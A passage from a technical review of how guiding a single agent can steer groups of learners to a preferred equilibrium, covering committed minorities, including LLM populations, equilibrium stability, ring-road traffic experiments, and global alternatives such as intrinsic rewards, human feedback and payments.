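Peysakhovich and Lerer ran their Stag Hunt with five agents on a star and in a fully connected group, varying the payoff for hunting alone and how many and which agents were prosocial. They drew on research that found behaviour spreads further through a network when it starts with central agents. Making only the centre of the star prosocial could greatly increase the chance that the whole group hunted. In the fully connected group, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

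The ordering condition gives the same ranking of the two networks, but it doesn't predict these results directly, because a prosocial agent is not committed. It still has a threshold, which depends on the network, and can give up. Suppose the payoff for hunting alone is −2 and a prosocial agent with *a* = 0.5 gives equal weight to its own average payoff and the others' average payoff.

| Agent | Share of neighbours that must hunt before it hunts |
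|---|---|
| Selfish, on either network | 0.75 |
| Prosocial, at the centre of the star | 0.375 |
| Prosocial, fully connected | 0.6 |

The centre of the star is each leaf's only partner, so its choice affects the leaf's whole payoff. In the fully connected group, an agent's choice affects only a quarter of each other agent's payoff. A prosocial agent there has less reason to hunt for the others' sake, and if it does hunt, its choice is a smaller share of what the others observe. If everyone starts out expecting half of the others to hunt, the prosocial centre hunts at first, but the prosocial agent in the fully connected group forages like everyone else.

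Even the centre may stop hunting before the leaves join. With the slow belief learners and even start from the earlier examples, the leaves join in time only if the payoff for hunting alone is above −1. A centre committed to hunting would convert the leaves however large the penalty for hunting alone.

In the weak-link game, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 100 groups per setting and found poor coordination even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiplier was high. Judging by the payoffs, this is probably because every agent already receives the same reward from the project, so caring about the others only reduces how heavily an agent weighs its own effort. An agent that gives half its weight to the group's average reward counts each unit of effort as a loss of 0.6 instead of 1. When everyone chooses 0, extra effort by one agent still lowers its utility and produces nothing, so the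 worst outcome remains an equilibrium however many agents are prosocial. With random partners, A would still have to exceed 778 to justify the last unit of effort.

### Committed minorities in larger groups

Researchers who study social conventions ask how large a committed minority must be to overturn one. They often use the naming game, in which randomly paired agents try to choose the same name for something. If both names are equally good, the switching threshold is 0.5, so agents that responded to the whole group's behaviour would switch only when half of it used the new name. In experiments and simulations, a smaller share is often enough.

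Short memories are one reason. An agent that remembers only a few partners will sometimes meet several committed agents in a row and switch, which makes the next agent more likely to switch too. Suppose each agent remembers its last three partners and uses the name that most of them used. Let c be the committed share of a large group and x the share of the group that uses the new name. An uncommitted agent uses the new name with probability 3x² − 2x³, so the group can settle only where

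x = c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³)

If c is below 1/9, one solution has x below 0.25, and a group that starts with the old name stops there. If c is above 1/9, the only solution is x = 1, so everyone switches. The same calculation for other memory lengths gives:

| Partners remembered | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any, so a single agent is enough in the end |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 11 | 24% |
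| Very many | Close to 50% |

*Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) found a similar pattern in simulations of 10,000 agents. The minority share needed to overturn a convention rose with memory length, but more and more slowly, apart from an irregularity that the paper calls "doubling". Smaller groups tipped at smaller shares, presumably because chance matters more in them. Some runs were too short for even a large enough minority to overturn the convention.

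The best-known experiment with people is by Centola and colleagues (2018). Participants played a coordination game of this kind, and the researchers added a minority that always promoted an alternative. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) calls the experiment a test of the naming game and reports that the results matched the model's predictions. The critical share for the minority was about 25%, and at that share one agent is enough only in a group of four or fewer.

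*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) compares this result with other estimates of the critical share. Theoretical models give 10% to 40%. Estimates from studies outside the laboratory range from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership. These studies are harder to interpret because nobody controls who is committed or what else is changing.

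One agent has more influence before a convention exists. *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (Sen and Airiau, 2007) studies this earlier stage, in which agents develop a norm by learning from repeated encounters with each other. In the memory model above, committed agents, however few, will bring a large, evenly split group to their name, because they create a slight majority that then grows. In a small group, chance can outweigh one agent's influence. If 23 agents pick between two names at random and a 24th always uses the new one, the new name starts ahead 50% of the time and behind 34% of the time. If all 24 picked at random, each figure would be 42%. A designer who can commit only one agent should therefore do it at the start of training.

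### Groups of language models

Ashery and colleagues ran the naming game with groups of 24 or 48 agents, each controlled by a large language model. At each step, two random agents each picked one of two letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. The prompt included an agent's last three or five interactions, depending on the model, but not the fact that it belonged to a group. The researchers filled every agent's memory with one letter and then made some agents always choose the other.

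The critical share was as low as 2% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, or one agent in a group of 48, and as high as 67% with Llama-2-70b-Chat, or 16 of 24 agents. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a group that started on the weaker letter switched without any committed agents.

The payoffs are the same for both letters, so they can't explain this range. The critical share varied because of a preference that appeared only once agents had some history. An agent using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose almost evenly between Q and M on its first turn. But if it had played M and then Q, and its partner had chosen the other letter both times, it chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Such differences build up over repeated encounters until the group favours M. So in the easiest case, where a single agent was enough, it was helping the group move to a convention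 the group already leaned towards. Overturning the stronger letter took a larger minority.

For three of the four models, the researchers counted a minority as large enough only if the group switched within 30 rounds, so some smaller minorities might have succeeded with more time.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, used four other models and measured the critical share in both directions for every pair of conventions in several sets, one of which contained eight names for emotions. They combined simulations with equations for very large groups. These results are for groups that use a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1:

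| Change of convention | Committed share needed | Share needed for the reverse change |
|---|---|---|
| VI to V | 3% | Over 63% |
| V to I | 21% | 29% |
| VIII to II | None, the group switches by itself | Impossible at any share |

In small groups, the share of committed agents needed to convert the group could vary considerably from run to run. As groups grew, this critical share settled at a fixed value for each pair of conventions. The number of committed agents needed therefore grows in proportion to the group, and even a critical share of 3% would mean 30 agents in a group of 1,000.

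A committed minority can sometimes move the group to a third convention first and then to the one it wants, much as the leader in Stone and colleagues' work went through an intermediate action. For some pairs of conventions, this was the only way to make the change. However, fewer than 10% of these two-step routes needed a smaller committed share of the group, added over both steps, than the direct change.

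It is unclear how far these figures apply to reinforcement learners. The language models didn't update their parameters during the game, and their preferences between arbitrary names came from earlier training. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites assessments that found language-model agents inconsistent and biased in social simulations, and uses simple rule-based agents instead. In its simulations, the tipping point depended on the network and on how the agents moved. A critical share measured with random pairing may therefore be wrong for a group whose agents keep meeting the same few neighbours.

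### Choosing the targeted agent

When the payoffs and the network are known, the designer can run the ordering test once for each candidate agent. This is more reliable than choosing the agent with the most links. Suppose companies A, B, C, D and E all deal with one another, and the only other links are E–F, F–G and G–H. They play the original warehouse game, with p* = 0.4.

| Committed company | Number of links | Companies that follow |
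|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | None |
| E | 5 | F, G and H |
| F | 2 | G and H |
| H | 1 | G and F |

Company A has four links but converts nobody, because each of its neighbours has at least three other neighbours that still prioritise speed. H has one link and converts two companies. E converts the most, but no single company converts the whole group. Two would be enough if the designer chose A and B, since C and D would then see two cooperators among their four neighbours and the change would spread. Choosing E and H would not work, because H would have followed E anyway. *The Impact of Social Placement of Non-Learning Agents on Convention Emergence* (Griffiths and Anand, 2012) studies the same problem in groups of learners, where the designer decides where in a network to place agents with fixed strategies.

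Agents can also differ in how easily they follow. In a fully connected group, the best agent to commit is the one that is hardest to convert. Suppose four agents need to see 1, 2, 3 and 4 cooperators, and a fifth never cooperates by choice. If the designer commits the fifth, the others follow one after another. If the designer instead commits the agent that needs only 1, nobody follows, because the next agent needs to see 2. Committing the most resistant agent always ensures that the remaining agents are as easy to convert as possible, but if the designer uses a bonus to commit it, that agent will also need the largest one.

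Liu and colleagues tested which agent to guide in a version of their landmark task where one agent moved five times as fast as the other two. All three were independent Q-learners. The team did modestly better when PSI guided one of the slower agents than when it guided the fast one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty was getting the two slower agents to coordinate, which guiding the fast agent did not solve.

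That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. A test could use two fast agents and one slow one. If coordination between similar agents is the bottleneck, guiding one of the fast agents should work better. The ordering condition can't settle the question because it requires cooperating to become more attractive as others do it, while a landmark becomes less attractive when another agent is already going there.

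Liu and colleagues leave a general rule for choosing the targeted agent to future work. They suggest basing it on empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. Their own test is a reason for caution because the fast agent was the worse choice, even though it can reach more places in the same time and would probably score higher on empowerment.

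## Whether the equilibrium lasts

Once a group has reached the preferred equilibrium, the designer may want to stop paying the bonus or let the committed agent choose for itself again. Whether the group stays where it is depends on three kinds of stability:

- **Equilibrium:** no agent gains by deviating alone. This depends only on the payoffs.
- **Recovery:** the group returns after a small disturbance. This also depends on how the agents learn. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, give the standard definition from control theory, which has two parts. A system that starts close enough to the target state stays close to it, and it eventually gets back there.
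- **Persistence:** the outcome survives when the intervention stops.

An outcome can have one of these properties and lack another, as three examples from earlier sections show.

| Outcome | Equilibrium? | Recovery? | Persistence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies optimise space after A's commitment | Yes | Yes | Yes, if A stays committed for long enough |
| In the prisoner's dilemma, the targeted agent cooperates for a bonus above 1 and the other defects | Only with the bonus | Only with the bonus | No |
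| Both companies randomise at the odds that leave the other indifferent | Yes | No | No, the next disturbance ends it |

### When to release the committed agent

Because (9,9) is a strict equilibrium of both warehouse games, it can outlast the commitment, but the designer can still release company A too early. In the earlier example of the harder game, A starts out 90% confident that B will optimise space, B starts out 30% confident that A will, and a committed A needs six rounds to persuade B to switch. If A keeps updating its belief during those rounds, seeing B prioritise speed six times lowers its confidence to 48%, below the threshold of 62.5%.

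If the designer releases A at this point, A goes back to speed just as B switches to space. B loses confidence after one round, and the pair ends at (5,5). If A stays committed for three more rounds, its belief recovers to 0.62. It then prioritises speed once, sees B optimise space again, and the pair settles at (9,9). The designer therefore has to keep A committed until A expects cooperation, which takes longer than teaching B to expect it.

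The same reasoning applies to a bonus. In the matching game, a bonus above 1 brings the pair to (A,A), where the targeted agent earns 1 from the match alone and would earn nothing by switching. The designer can stop paying once the agent has learned this. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns the targeted agent more as soon as the bonus stops, so it soon stops cooperating.

### Holding a learner at a mixed strategy

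Suppose the designer wants company B to optimise space half the time in the harder game. The controllability criterion of Zhang and colleagues shows that A can bring an FTRL learner to this mix, but it doesn't show that the learner will stay there. B stays at 50% only while A keeps it indifferent by optimising space with probability 0.625. If A used 0.65, a learner with the entropy regulariser would drift from 50% to 90% in about 11 units of time.

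Even at exactly 0.625, B does not recover from a disturbance on its own. If one moves B to 60%, B stays there until A corrects it, so A has to keep watching and adjusting. If A goes back to maximising its own payoff, it will prioritise speed, which is its better action against a partner that plays each action half the time, and B will then learn to do the same.

A temporary mix is enough for some purposes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a controller that needs a population to adopt a certain mix for a while to prevent a failure in a routing network. They also point out that guarantees for no-regret learners usually concern average behaviour, which can converge even while the agents' strategies keep changing. Such a guarantee doesn't show that a group will stay at an equilibrium. Another agent can also disturb any group that a single agent can steer.

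### How many mistakes an equilibrium can absorb

A strict equilibrium recovers from small disturbances, but a long enough run of mistakes can still end it. Suppose both companies are certain of each other's behaviour and move their beliefs a tenth of the way towards what they see. One company then repeatedly takes the wrong action by accident. The table shows how many consecutive mistakes move the pair to the other equilibrium.

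| Move | Original game (p* = 0.4) | Harder game (p* = 0.625) |
|---|---|---|
| From (9,9) to (5,5) | 16 | 7 |
| From (5,5) to (9,9) | 7 | 18 |

In the harder game, the pair recovers from six mistakes at (9,9) but not from seven, and the better equilibrium is easier to leave than the worse one.

Two papers from 1993 turned this comparison into a general theory. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob studied a population whose members move towards the action that does best against the current population but occasionally choose at random. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, agents respond to a sample of past play and occasionally make mistakes. Both papers examine where the population spends its time in the long run as mistakes become very rare. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not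 shrink to zero.

In a symmetric game with two actions and two strict equilibria, the answer is the risk-dominant equilibrium. The reason is a matter of counting. In a group of N agents that all meet each other, leaving the bad equilibrium takes simultaneous mistakes by about p*N agents, and leaving the good one takes about (1 − p*)N. If each agent errs independently with a small probability ε, these events have probabilities of roughly

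ε^(p*N) and ε^((1 − p*)N)

When p* is above 0.5, the first is far smaller than the second, and the ratio between them approaches zero as ε does. The group therefore leaves the good equilibrium much more readily than it returns. A designer can push the companies in the harder game to (9,9), but if they keep making mistakes, they will eventually fall back to (5,5) and spend most of their time there. In the original game, the same mistakes favour (9,9), so a push only speeds up a change that would happen anyway.

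### How long the long run is

The theory describes behavior in the limit, which can take anywhere from a few rounds to longer than any system will run to appear. Suppose ten companies all deal with one another in the harder game, and each responds to what the others did in the last round. It then takes four simultaneous mistakes to end the good equilibrium and seven to end the bad one.

| Chance that a company errs in a round | Average wait to leave the good equilibrium | Average wait to leave the bad equilibrium |
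|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500,000 rounds | 860 billion rounds |
| 5% | 970 rounds | 12 million rounds |
| 10% | 78 rounds | 110,000 rounds |

At 5%, the group spends less than one round in 10,000 at the good equilibrium. In the original game, the two columns change places.

With 100 companies and a 5% error rate, the good equilibrium of the harder game lasts about 10²³ rounds on average. Having many companies doesn't give the same protection on a ring, where each company deals only with its two neighbours. If two neighbouring companies err in the same round, each has one neighbour out of two prioritising speed, which is enough to keep both prioritising speed and to convert the companies on either side. A single pair of errors can therefore undo the good equilibrium, much as one committed company could convert everyone on a ring in the original game. In a ring of 100 with a 5% error rate, some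 neighbouring pair errs together about once every five rounds.

Reinforcement learners make such mistakes when they explore. In the landmark task of Liu and colleagues, the Q-learners still chose a random action between 2% and 10% of the time at the end of their exploration schedule. The waits above don't apply directly to such learners, because they change their estimates gradually. But a slower learner generally needs a longer run of mistakes before it switches.

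The drift stops once the designer freezes the policies, because the agents no longer learn from mistakes. Whether the group recovers from a mistake then depends on how the fixed policies respond to it. For example, Pavlov players return to cooperation, while grim players usually don't.

### Leaving the intervention in place

If one committed agent can convert the whole group, keeping that agent committed solves the problem of drift. The bad equilibrium doesn't exist while the agent stays committed, so the others return to the good one after any run of mistakes. This holds for a pair in either warehouse game and for a star network with a committed centre.

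In the group of ten, one committed company helps much less because it cannot convert the rest. With a 5% error rate in the harder game, it lengthens the average stay at the good equilibrium from 970 rounds to about 1,600. It also shortens the wait to return from 12 million rounds to about 870,000, because the others now need six simultaneous mistakes instead of seven. The group still spends over 99% of its time at the bad equilibrium.

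A small permanent bonus can matter more when the two equilibria are equally good. In the matching game without a bonus, the two are equally easy to leave, so rare mistakes make neither more likely in the long run. With a bonus of 0.4 for playing A, the targeted agent leaves (B,B) once it expects A with probability above 0.3. Leaving (A,A) requires the other agent to expect B with probability above 0.5, or the targeted agent to expect it with probability above 0.7. The bonus therefore makes (A,A) the long-run outcome for as long as the designer pays it, although it is too small to remove (B,B) as an equilibrium.

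### Noise in Hanabi

Liu and colleagues tested how well PSI copes with noise in what the players observe. They used "The Chop", the convention of discarding the newest card without a hint, and distorted the players' beliefs about which cards they held. All three tests used PQN-VDN, the algorithm that trains the players on a pooled reward.

| When there was noise | Noise level | Task score with PSI | Following the convention with PSI |
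|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | 0.2 | Generally higher than without guidance | Still effective |
| Training only | 0.05 | Higher than without guidance | About the same as unguided players with separate networks |
| Testing only | 0.02 | About the same as unguided players that share a network | No significant gain over unguided players with separate networks |

The gain in following the convention disappeared in the two least noisy of the three tests. A difference between training and testing conditions therefore seems to do more damage than noise the players can get used to. But the tests can't separate the effects of noise level and timing, because both changed together.

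The loss is surprising because the noise doesn't change which discard is correct. The Chop depends on how long the player has held each card and which cards have hints, not on what the cards are. Presumably the targeted agent's network had learned to base its discards partly on the beliefs that the noise distorted. The result matters for a designer who trains agents in a simulator and uses them elsewhere, since even a small change in the observations cancelled the guidance's effect on the convention.

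These tests also do not show how the group responds when a player makes a wrong move. The noise affected what the players saw, and no experiment forced a player to break the convention to see whether the pair would return to it.

### Removing the intervention

Under the theory behind PSI, players who have reached the preferred equilibrium should keep following the convention when the bonus stops, because this equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues use the term, is already an equilibrium of the task. A player that is indifferent between following the convention and deviating might still drift away. If the targeted agent follows the convention only for the bonus, its compliance should fade as training continues without it.

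The paper does not report an experiment that tests this. A designer could train a pair with PSI, then set the bonus to zero, replace the guidance input with a constant and continue training. The bonus and the input should be changed separately, because stopping the bonus affects only later learning, while changing the input to a Q-learner's network can change its actions immediately. In the actor-critic versions, where the guidance goes to the critic, removing it should not affect how a trained agent acts.

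The closest evidence from reinforcement learning comes from Babes and colleagues, who shaped one agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The shaping was equivalent to giving the agent different initial estimates, so it amounted to a single change before the first round, yet the worse runs were still better at the end of training than they were without it. A temporary change to one agent can therefore have a lasting effect, at least in a small game where cooperation is already an equilibrium.

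### One car on a ring road

Traffic researchers have switched off the control of a single agent and measured the effect. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre, single-lane circular track. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap that opened. In each of three experiments, a stop-and-go wave appeared within one to three minutes, without any junctions, lane changes or obstacles to cause it.

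The researchers then changed how one car drove. It kept close to the average speed of the traffic, letting a gap open when the car ahead sped up and closing it when that car slowed down. This gave the drivers behind a steadier car to follow. In experiment A, a computer held a speed that an outside observer chose. In experiment B, a trained human driver did the same. In experiment C, the computer estimated the right speed from the car's average over the last 38 seconds, about one lap.

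| | A: computer, speed set from outside | B: human driver | C: computer, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Cars per hour | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

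Each cell compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control, so the figures for A and B show the method's results at a well-chosen speed. The results depended heavily on that speed. In experiment A, they were best at 7.5 m/s, almost exactly the average speed of the traffic. At 8 m/s, the controlled car kept catching up with the car ahead and having to slow down, and the wave returned.

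The wave also returned when the control stopped. In experiment B, the driver went back to normal driving after 300 seconds. Over the remaining 109 seconds, the standard deviation of speed rose from 1.19 to 2.25 m/s and hard braking rose from 2.27 to 9.43 events, almost the same as before the intervention. In experiment A, the standard deviation rose only from 1.14 to 1.44 m/s in the 104 seconds after computer control ended, but the wave reappeared by the end. Experiment C ended with the controller still on.

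This is different from a group of companies leaving (9,9). Steady flow is a physical equilibrium, because cars travelling at the same speed and spacing would continue to do so if nothing disturbed them. It is not a Nash equilibrium that the drivers had learned, and the experiments did not measure whether any driver could gain by driving differently. Hayat and colleagues explain that steady flow in dense traffic is unstable without a controlled car, so small differences in speed grow. The wave lasts without any control. According to a summary of the ring-road work in *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), it becomes stable after about 90 seconds, with every car periodically speeding up and braking. The controlled car therefore has to keep responding to the traffic, much as company A has to keep correcting a learner it wants to hold at 50%.

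### One car on a highway

Hayat and colleagues tested a similar idea on a four-lane highway near Nashville during the morning rush hour in November 2022. Their car was one of 100 automated vehicles in a larger experiment, which used several controllers. Roadside cameras tracked the surrounding traffic, and the researchers analysed one wave as it passed the car.

Speed variance was 19.6 m²/s² among the vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of the automated car and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 metres behind it, a reduction of 52%. The effect weakened as the researchers included vehicles further behind. In a lane without an automated vehicle, the same wave travelled through the whole stretch.

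| Vehicles included behind the car | Variance of speed compared with the 1,400 metres ahead |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

The paper's introduction gives a 50% reduction over 1.4 km behind the car, but its table shows no reduction at that distance, so the 1.4 km must refer to the stretch ahead. Hayat and colleagues also describe the effect as similar to the one on the ring road, over about twice the length. But the effect was weaker when measured by standard deviation, because a 52% reduction in variance is only a 31% reduction in standard deviation, compared with 50% to 81% on the ring road.

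On the ring, every car was within 260 metres of the controlled car, whose influence travelled around the ring and back to it. On the highway, speed oscillations began to reappear about 600 metres behind the controlled car while it was still smoothing the traffic. A single car in an open stream of traffic therefore has to keep acting, and even then it steadies only the vehicles close behind it.

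## One agent or all of them: the trade-offs against global guidance

Global guidance lets a designer steer every agent, such as every car on a highway, so the designer doesn't depend on how far one car's influence reaches. It usually works through intrinsic rewards for every agent, human feedback on the whole group, or payments. It requires more access and information than guiding one agent, and it doesn't always work better.

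### One large bonus or several small ones

In the matching game, two agents each earn 1 when they choose the same action, and the designer pays a bonus for playing A. Suppose the designer can offer only a fixed amount per round. The table compares giving the full amount to one agent with splitting it between the two, using the slow belief learners from the earlier examples.

| Bonus for playing A | Starting points that lead to (A,A) | Is (B,B) still an equilibrium? |
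|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to one agent | 74% | Yes |
| 0.2 to each | 73% | Yes |
| 0.8 to one agent | 92% | Yes |
| 0.4 to each | 87% | Yes |
| 1.02 to one agent | 100% | No |
| 0.51 to each | 92% | Yes |

Concentrating the bonus works better at every level, because an agent with the whole bonus keeps playing A for longer than one with half of it, and its partner needs no bonus once it expects A. (Prosocial rewards can behave differently, since the second prosocial agent helped more than the first in the riskier Stag Hunt.)

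One bonus is no longer enough when ten companies all deal with one another. In the harder warehouse game, a company at the bad equilibrium loses 5 if it is the only one to optimise space. Each other company that optimises space subtracts 8/9 from this loss, so once six companies do it, the remaining four gain by joining them.

| Who receives a bonus | Size of each bonus | Total offered per round |
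|---|---|---|
| One company | Any | The others don't follow |
| All ten | Just over 5 | About 50 |
| Six | Just over 5 | About 30 |
| Six, in decreasing amounts | Just over 5, 4.11, 3.22, 2.33, 1.44 and 0.56 | About 17 |

In the last row, each company after the first gets a bonus large enough to make it switch once the company before it has switched. The designer can stop paying once all ten have switched. Guiding all ten would cost about three times as much for the same result.

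### Intrinsic rewards for every agent

When a team shares one task reward, an agent can't tell whether its own action or a teammate's earned it. LIIR, which Du, Han and colleagues introduced in 2019, deals with this by learning a separate intrinsic reward for each agent. Agent i trains on

rᵢ = task reward + λ × intrinsic reward of agent i

where λ is a weight that the designer sets. Training alternates between two updates:

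1. Each agent changes its policy to increase rᵢ.
2. The algorithm changes each agent's intrinsic reward function so that the policy it produces earns more task reward.

The second update uses the chain rule to multiply the effect of agent i's policy on the task reward by the effect of the intrinsic reward on that policy. The intrinsic rewards are therefore optimized only for the task reward, which limits how much they can influence equilibrium selection.

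Suppose the companies in the harder warehouse game share their total payoff, which is 18 at the good equilibrium, 10 at the bad one and 6 for a mismatch. If company B optimises space with probability q, the expected total changes at a rate of 16q − 4 as company A raises its probability of optimising space. When q is below 0.25, this rate is negative, so LIIR would raise A's intrinsic reward for speed. If both companies start below 0.25, the learned rewards move them towards the bad equilibrium. LIIR also doesn't distinguish between equally good equilibria, so in Hanabi it could help a team score higher, but it wouldn't favour the 5 Save convention over another that scores just as well.

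*AIIR-MIX* (2023) replaces the simple sum of task reward and intrinsic reward with a network that adjusts how it mixes the two as the situation changes. It reports learning better policies than several leading methods in StarCraft II battles.

*Social influence as intrinsic motivation for multi-agent deep reinforcement learning*, by Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), rewards an agent for affecting what the others do. The reward for taking action a is

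influence = Σⱼ D[P(aⱼ | a) ‖ P(aⱼ)]

The sum runs over the other agents j. P(aⱼ | a) gives the probabilities of agent j's actions after the influencer takes action a, and P(aⱼ) is their average over all the actions the influencer might have taken. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. If agent j would have acted the same way whatever the influencer did, its term is zero.

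In the basic version, the designer chooses which agents are influencers. They act first, and only they receive the influence reward, so a designer could use the method on a single agent. Using one influencer also saves computation, because each influencer must predict how every other agent would respond to each of its possible actions. In a group of ten with five actions each, one influencer needs 45 predictions per time step, whereas rewarding every agent for its influence on every other would take 450.

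However, the influence reward is the same for good and bad influence, and it discourages a leader from committing to the good action. Suppose B sees A's move in the warehouse and copies it 90% of the time. If A chooses at random, it receives a reward of 0.37 whether it leads B to space or to speed. If A instead optimises space 99% of the time, each choice of space earns it only 0.0003, because B's response is close to what one would expect without seeing A's move, while a rare switch to speed earns it 1.69.

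*MAGIC*, by Yu, Cong and colleagues, measures influence over several time steps and uses a gate to decide when to reward it. The gate is based on advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average. This presumably avoids rewarding agents for influence that doesn't help.

LAIES, from *Lazy agents* by Boyin Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023), rewards agents for changing their external environment, such as the position of the ball in a football game, instead of for influencing each other. It is designed for teams with sparse rewards, where some agents learn to leave the work to their teammates. One component of the reward, individual diligence, measures the effect of a single agent's action. The other, collaborative diligence, measures the agents' combined effect and requires access to all their actions during training.

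Some global methods are designed to make agents predictable, which Liu and colleagues say is what made PSI work in the landmark task. *DCIR* (2023) describes one, ELIGN, which rewards agents for doing what their neighbours expect. *DCIR* objects that such rewards always encourage consistent behaviour or always encourage diverse behaviour, when agents should learn which one suits the situation. Behaviour can also be predictable at a bad equilibrium, where each company correctly expects the other to prioritise speed.

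Global rewards have a clearer advantage when the agents seldom discover the good outcome. In the Markov Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent had little effect because the agents rarely caught the stag together. Li's *TMAE* builds a causal model of how different parts of the state affect a sparse reward, and uses it to direct exploration to the parts that matter most. ("Targeted" in the title refers to these parts of the state, not to a single agent.) If such a method sent both hunters towards the stag, they would catch it together more often, which one agent cannot bring about alone.

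### Human feedback on the whole group

A learned reward can't supply a preference that the task reward doesn't contain, but a person can. In *M3HF* (2025), Ziyan Wang, Zhicheng Zhang and colleagues collect such preferences in several phases:

1. The agents train for a while, and then training pauses.
2. A person watches them and comments in ordinary language.
3. A large language model works out which agents each comment concerns.
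4. The system turns the comments into new reward functions by filling in prepared templates.
5. Training resumes with these functions added to the agents' rewards.

The comments may be wrong or unhelpful, so each new function has a weight that decays over time and depends on how well the agents perform. The person doesn't have to write code or calculate payoffs, but does have to watch the group again in every phase. As a group grows, it becomes harder to see whose behaviour is causing a problem. A person could also comment on just one agent, and so use the system to carry out a targeted intervention.

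Other methods ask for comparisons instead of comments. The person sees two recordings and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict the choices. In a standard version, the probability of preferring the first recording is

1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the recordings. When agents have different interests, the person has to compare the recordings from each agent's point of view.

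Natalia Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent reinforcement learning from human feedback*, ask which recordings are needed to find a Nash equilibrium from such comparisons alone. Theory shows that recordings of good behaviour can be enough for a single agent. The paper proves that they are not enough for a group, and that the data should also include the outcomes in which one agent deviates while the others keep to the equilibrium, a condition called unilateral coverage.

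For example, if all the warehouse recordings show both companies optimising space, we can learn that each earns 9, but not what a company would earn if it alone switched to speed. If it would earn 6, this outcome is an equilibrium, but if it would earn 12, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. For ten companies with two actions each, unilateral coverage requires only 11 of the 1,024 joint actions, but someone has to make the agents take the wrong actions so that the person can judge the results.

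With two companies, a targeted intervention needs less of this feedback if A stays fully committed. The designer then only has to know whether B prefers to optimise space when A does, which takes one comparison. If the designer wants to release A later, A's preference matters too, and the data must again include both deviations.

In a larger group, the two approaches need partly different data. The 11 joint actions show whether ten companies will stay at the good equilibrium, but not whether one company can lead the others to it. That depends on what each company prefers when only one, two or three of the others have switched. Unilateral coverage leaves out most of those cases, because people judge only joint actions at or near full coordination.

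### Paying the learners

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023), a mediator watches the agents play a game repeatedly and makes nonnegative payments to them that depend on what they do. The agents only need to be no-regret learners, meaning that their regret (how much less they have earned than they would have with the best fixed policy) grows more slowly than the number of rounds T.

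The mediator aims to make the agents' behaviour converge to a target equilibrium while shrinking the average payment per round to zero. With unlimited money, the first goal is trivial because the mediator can pay the agents to do anything.

The introduction gives a stag hunt with four starting points. Without payments, learning leads to the worse equilibrium from three of them. With payments that fade over time, the agents reach the better equilibrium.

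Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough to guarantee this as T grows. For example, suppose the agents are at (B,B) in the matching game and the mediator has a budget of 100. An agent gains by leaving (B,B) only if the mediator offers it more than 1 for playing A while its partner plays B. Suppose that whenever the mediator makes such an offer, one agent accepts it for that round and the other stays with B. The mediator pays more than 1 each time, so this can happen at most 99 times. Afterwards, the agents can play (B,B) forever without regret. Over a million rounds, the losses from 99 mismatches are negligible, so the pair still count as no-regret learners even though the mediator has failed to steer them away from (B,B).

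Such learners are contrived, and the belief learners from earlier would stay at (A,A) after a temporary bonus. The impossibility result still applies because the mediator wants a guarantee for every no-regret learner, including one that returns to its old behaviour after collecting the payments.

A budget that grows more slowly than T can provide that guarantee. The mediator makes two kinds of payment to each agent that takes its target action:

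- a small bonus α in every round
- compensation for any loss caused by the other agents' deviations.

Together, these payments make the target action better than any other by at least α, whatever the other agents do. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each agent's regret is at most √T. Every deviation adds at least α to an agent's regret, so each agent can deviate in at most √T/α rounds. In a two-agent game, the mediator pays each agent at most αT in bonuses and about √T/α in compensation. A larger α means fewer deviations but larger bonuses. Setting α = T^(−1/4) balances bonuses against compensation and gives the rate the paper proves for games with simultaneous moves.

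| Rounds | Bonus α | Share of rounds in which an agent deviates, at most | Average payment per agent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 1 trillion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.002 |

The average payment falls, but the total still rises from 2,000 to 2 billion per agent.

### Paying only one company

In the harder warehouse game, the mediator can steer the pair by paying only company A. It promises A a payment of 8 whenever A optimises space and B prioritises speed. If B prioritises speed, A then earns 8 from optimising space and 5 from prioritising speed. If B optimises space, A earns 9 and 6 respectively. Optimising space earns A 3 more in both cases, so the mediator doesn't need the small bonus.

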